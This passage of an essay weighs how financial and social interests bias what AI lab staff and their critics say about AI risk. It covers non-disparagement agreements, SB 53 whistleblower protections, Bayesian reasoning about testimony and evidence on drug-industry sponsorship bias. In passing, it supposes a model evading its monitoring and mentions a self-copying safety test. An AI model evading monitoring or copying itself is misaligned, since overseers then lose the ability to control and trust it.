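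Once inside, people also pick up their colleagues' beliefs. Carlsmith planned to guard against this by staying in touch with people who hold a range of views. He had also published his main opinions about AI before he joined Anthropic, so readers can compare them with what he says later. But he would not promise that his views would never move closer to those of his colleagues, who might be right. If his views change, readers will need to look at his reasons to find out whether he learned something or just came to agree with the people around him.

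He had heard that Anthropic's staff were overconfident about how far the company would put safety before ordinary business, and he planned to judge this once he saw the culture up close. He would have better evidence there, but the culture would also influence how he weighed it.

One commenter thought that having friends and colleagues who all believe something might bias a person more than owning shares does. The commenter concluded that lab staff should refuse shares and also make an explicit plan for resisting social pressure.

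### What Carlsmith may say

Carlsmith settled the limits on his public writing before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval for writing that is specifically about his work there, such as the design of Claude's constitution. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. He also planned to keep the communications staff informally updated about his writing on AI.

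The terms are generous, but they give him the least freedom on the subject he knows best as an insider. He can write that AI might cause extinction without asking anyone, but he needs permission to write that the work on Claude's constitution is going badly. Readers should therefore treat his general warnings as his own opinion, and remember that Anthropic has approved anything he publishes about his job.

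He admits that informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time could also keep him quiet. He says that being unable to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave, and he tries to arrange his finances so that he could afford to. He also says he would not feel obliged to speak out every time Anthropic did something he disagreed with, so his silence would not necessarily mean he approved.

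Carlsmith was a well-known writer when he negotiated these terms. A junior engineer may have less bargaining power, and may not think to ask.

Elmore argues that labs also discourage criticism from people who don't work for them. Some hope to be hired, she says, and others want to cooperate with friends at a lab or defer to them. One reply to her was that any powerful institution creates such incentives, that they seem stronger among people who want jobs in AI policy, and that a lab job can give someone a better platform for discussing the risks.

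### Agreements not to criticize the company

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. She wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many this was probably worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) quotes a clause requiring the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever".

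Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In the statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. But documents leaked to Vox showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, as Gizmodo reported. He may have signed without reading the clause, but employees still had good reason to take the threat seriously.

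On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones unless the obligation was mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that this covered a majority of past employees, so some may have remained bound. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots. Under the old terms, anyone who had signed could have risked their equity by making such an accusation.

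Anthropic had also used secret agreements, though with less money at stake. In the 2024 comment that Carlsmith thought misleading, McCandlish wrote that the company had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the terms. One reply objected that the agreements had plainly forbidden it. McCandlish responded that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements.

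Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement in return for a cash payment. Both sides promised not to make any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so even a true criticism could have broken the agreement. He could still report crimes and make disclosures protected by British employment law. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, which he considered unusually ethical.

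After Anthropic released him from the agreement at his request, Nanda wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company and had nothing very disparaging to say. His main criticism was that it seemed willing to push the frontier and had not explained its position clearly enough. His praise is more credible than it would have been while he was bound by the agreement. But he also said he would seriously consider working there again, which gave him another reason to speak well of the company.

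### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*, limits such agreements. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that developers may not adopt or enforce any rule or contract that stops employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a risk or violation, so the law can protect employees who are honestly mistaken.

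Insiders can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over staff at their company, or authorized investigators. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) lists kinds of retaliation that could get a developer into legal trouble, such as firing, demoting or harassing an employee, cutting their pay, or moving them to an undesirable role.

The list of recipients does not include journalists or the public. An engineer who tells the attorney general that a model has been evading its monitoring has much better protection than one who posts the same thing online. The law therefore helps regulators more than readers, who may hear nothing unless the regulator acts. It also gives little help to an employee who complains that the company is misleading people about its lobbying, unless doing so breaks the law or creates a catastrophic risk.

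### Why the direction of testimony matters

A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is usually stronger evidence than one that serves them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose an insider calls a model safe in 95% of the cases where it is safe and in 60% of the cases where it isn't. These numbers are invented. A listener who thinks safety and danger equally likely, and then hears "safe", should calculate:

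P(safe, given "safe") = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 61%

If the insider says "dangerous" instead, the calculation is:

P(dangerous, given "dangerous") = (0.40 × 0.5) ÷ (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 89%

The reassurance changes the listener's estimate by 11 percentage points, and the warning changes it by 39. A listener who ignored everything insiders said because they own shares would miss the warning as well as the reassurance.

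Ten insiders who say "safe" after forming their opinions independently should raise the probability of safety to 99%. If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the probability should stay at 61%. Daily contact among colleagues therefore makes their agreement less informative, even if it makes no individual more biased.

The same method shows how much information a non-disparagement agreement conceals. Suppose a former employee would publicly criticize an unsafe lab 40% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. If the employee is free to speak but says nothing, the probability that the lab is safe rises from 50% to 61%. If an agreement silences nine in ten of those who would have spoken, the probability rises only to 51%. A listener who doesn't know about the agreement will still think it is 61%, so keeping the agreement secret does extra harm.

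All this assumes that insiders gain by sounding reassuring. Many people believe the opposite, that lab staff talk about extinction because it makes their product seem powerful. The table includes an insider who gives a false alarm in 30% of safe cases, and a critic whose bias is equal and opposite to the first insider's.

| Speaker | Says "safe" when it is safe | Says "safe" when it is dangerous | Chance of safety after "safe" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
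|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider who gains by reassuring | 95% | 60% | 61% | 89% |
| Insider who may also gain by alarming | 70% | 60% | 54% | 57% |
| Critic who gains by alarming | 40% | 5% | 89% | 61% |

If alarming people is good for business, an insider's warning is little better as evidence than a reassurance. The suspicion that a warning serves business interests is more reasonable when an executive talks about superintelligence in general than when an employee criticizes their own company's work. For example, Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is hard to explain as advertising.

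### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has measured how much working for a frontier lab changes what people say about AI. Researchers have studied a similar question for decades in medicine, where companies pay for many of the studies of their own products.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compares company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Companies may partly be choosing to test products that are more likely to work, but the reviewers concluded that there was a bias that standard checks on a study's methods could not explain. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which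 treatment), and their conclusions matched their results less often.

Researchers can get a favourable answer by choosing what to measure. Falk-Delgado (2017) found that the advantage of trials funded by for-profit companies came mainly from drug trials that used surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for what patients care about, such as avoiding a stroke. AI labs use stand-ins too, such as the password test for self-copying. A lab can run such a test honestly and still have chosen one that makes its model look safer than it is.

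The bias may be greater when a study leaves more to the researchers' judgement. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* examined studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their price. The answer depends on many assumptions, and every study sponsored by a drug company reached a favourable conclusion about the drug.

Lab staff who write online are more like doctors writing an editorial than people running a trial. Cochrane's 2020 review *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* covers that kind of writing. Across guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews, documents by people with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the product they discussed (interval 1.09 to 1.44). For opinion pieces alone the figure was 2.62, but the interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so the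 true effect could be very large or absent. The reviewers also warned that many of the studies compared documents that differed in other ways, such as which drugs they discussed.

These figures can replace one of the invented numbers. If safe and dangerous models are equally likely, an expert who judges both kinds correctly 95% of the time will say "safe" in half of all cases. If the expert's interests raise that share by a factor of 1.27, and all the extra reassurances are about dangerous models, the expert will call 32% of dangerous models safe. Hearing "safe" then raises the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 75%, compared with 95% for an unbiased expert and 61% for the insider in the first example. With a bias like the one in drug research, insiders' reassurances would therefore still be considerable evidence of safety, though lab staff could be more or less biased than that.

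### The critics' interests

Critics have interests too. A campaign group needs donors, who may give less if its leaders say the danger has shrunk. A blogger needs readers, and an author whose book predicts extinction would be embarrassed to retract the prediction. Critics are self-selected too, since few people who think the labs are doing a good job join protests against them. Protesters then spend much of their time with people who agree with them.

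Most critics have much less money at stake than someone with Anthropic shares, but other interests can also bias people. The 2020 Cochrane review found one study of non-financial interests, which looked at 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, which radiologists carry out. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77. Still, a critic who has spent ten years warning about AI may be as attached to that work as a radiologist is to screening.

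Critics' concessions therefore deserve extra weight. Stein-Perlman's statement that Anthropic was the best frontier lab on safety is better evidence for Anthropic than the same words from its staff would be. Coxon's remark that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors made his story less dramatic, so it deserves more weight than a similar assurance from someone who still works there.

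Some outsiders also depend on the labs. AI companies have given grants to independent safety researchers, and researchers who hope for a grant or a job have a reason to soften their criticism.

### What readers have to take on trust

A speaker's interests are a reason to give less weight to what they report, but they don't refute an argument. Carlsmith's case against stopping unilaterally rests on a payoff table, and what follows from those payoffs doesn't depend on who employs him. But his interests could have influenced which payoffs he chose, so a reader should check the assumptions as well as the reasoning.

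Insiders' objections differ in how much of them a reader can check without trusting anyone at a lab:

| Objection | What readers must take on trust | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Critics lack inside information | What the hidden facts are and whom they favour | Published policies, test reports and laws |
| Critics have not built these systems | What builders have learned from experience | Dated forecasts and published experiments |
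| Labs cannot adopt what critics ask for | How much a change would upset or delay | Whether a rival or a law already requires it |
| Asking labs to stop is unrealistic | What executives privately expect rivals to do | The reasoning about payoffs, and announced pauses |
| A less careful person would take the job | Who else applied and how good they were | The arithmetic of replacement |
| Harsh criticism damages credibility | What politicians say in private meetings | Polls, experiments and votes |
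| Hostility drives staff away | Why a particular employee stopped posting | The hostile comments themselves |

Conflicts of interest weaken the first objection most, because when an insider says that secret facts favour the company, readers have only the insider's word to assess. They weaken the last objection much less, because Hatfield-Dodds gains little by saying that arguing online exhausts him, and readers can look at the comments he received.

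An employee with confidential evidence can still make a claim that others can test later. Hatfield-Dodds could have said which of Samin's statements were false without revealing how he knew. If documents or evaluators' reports later proved him right, readers would have good reason to believe him the next time he could not show his evidence.
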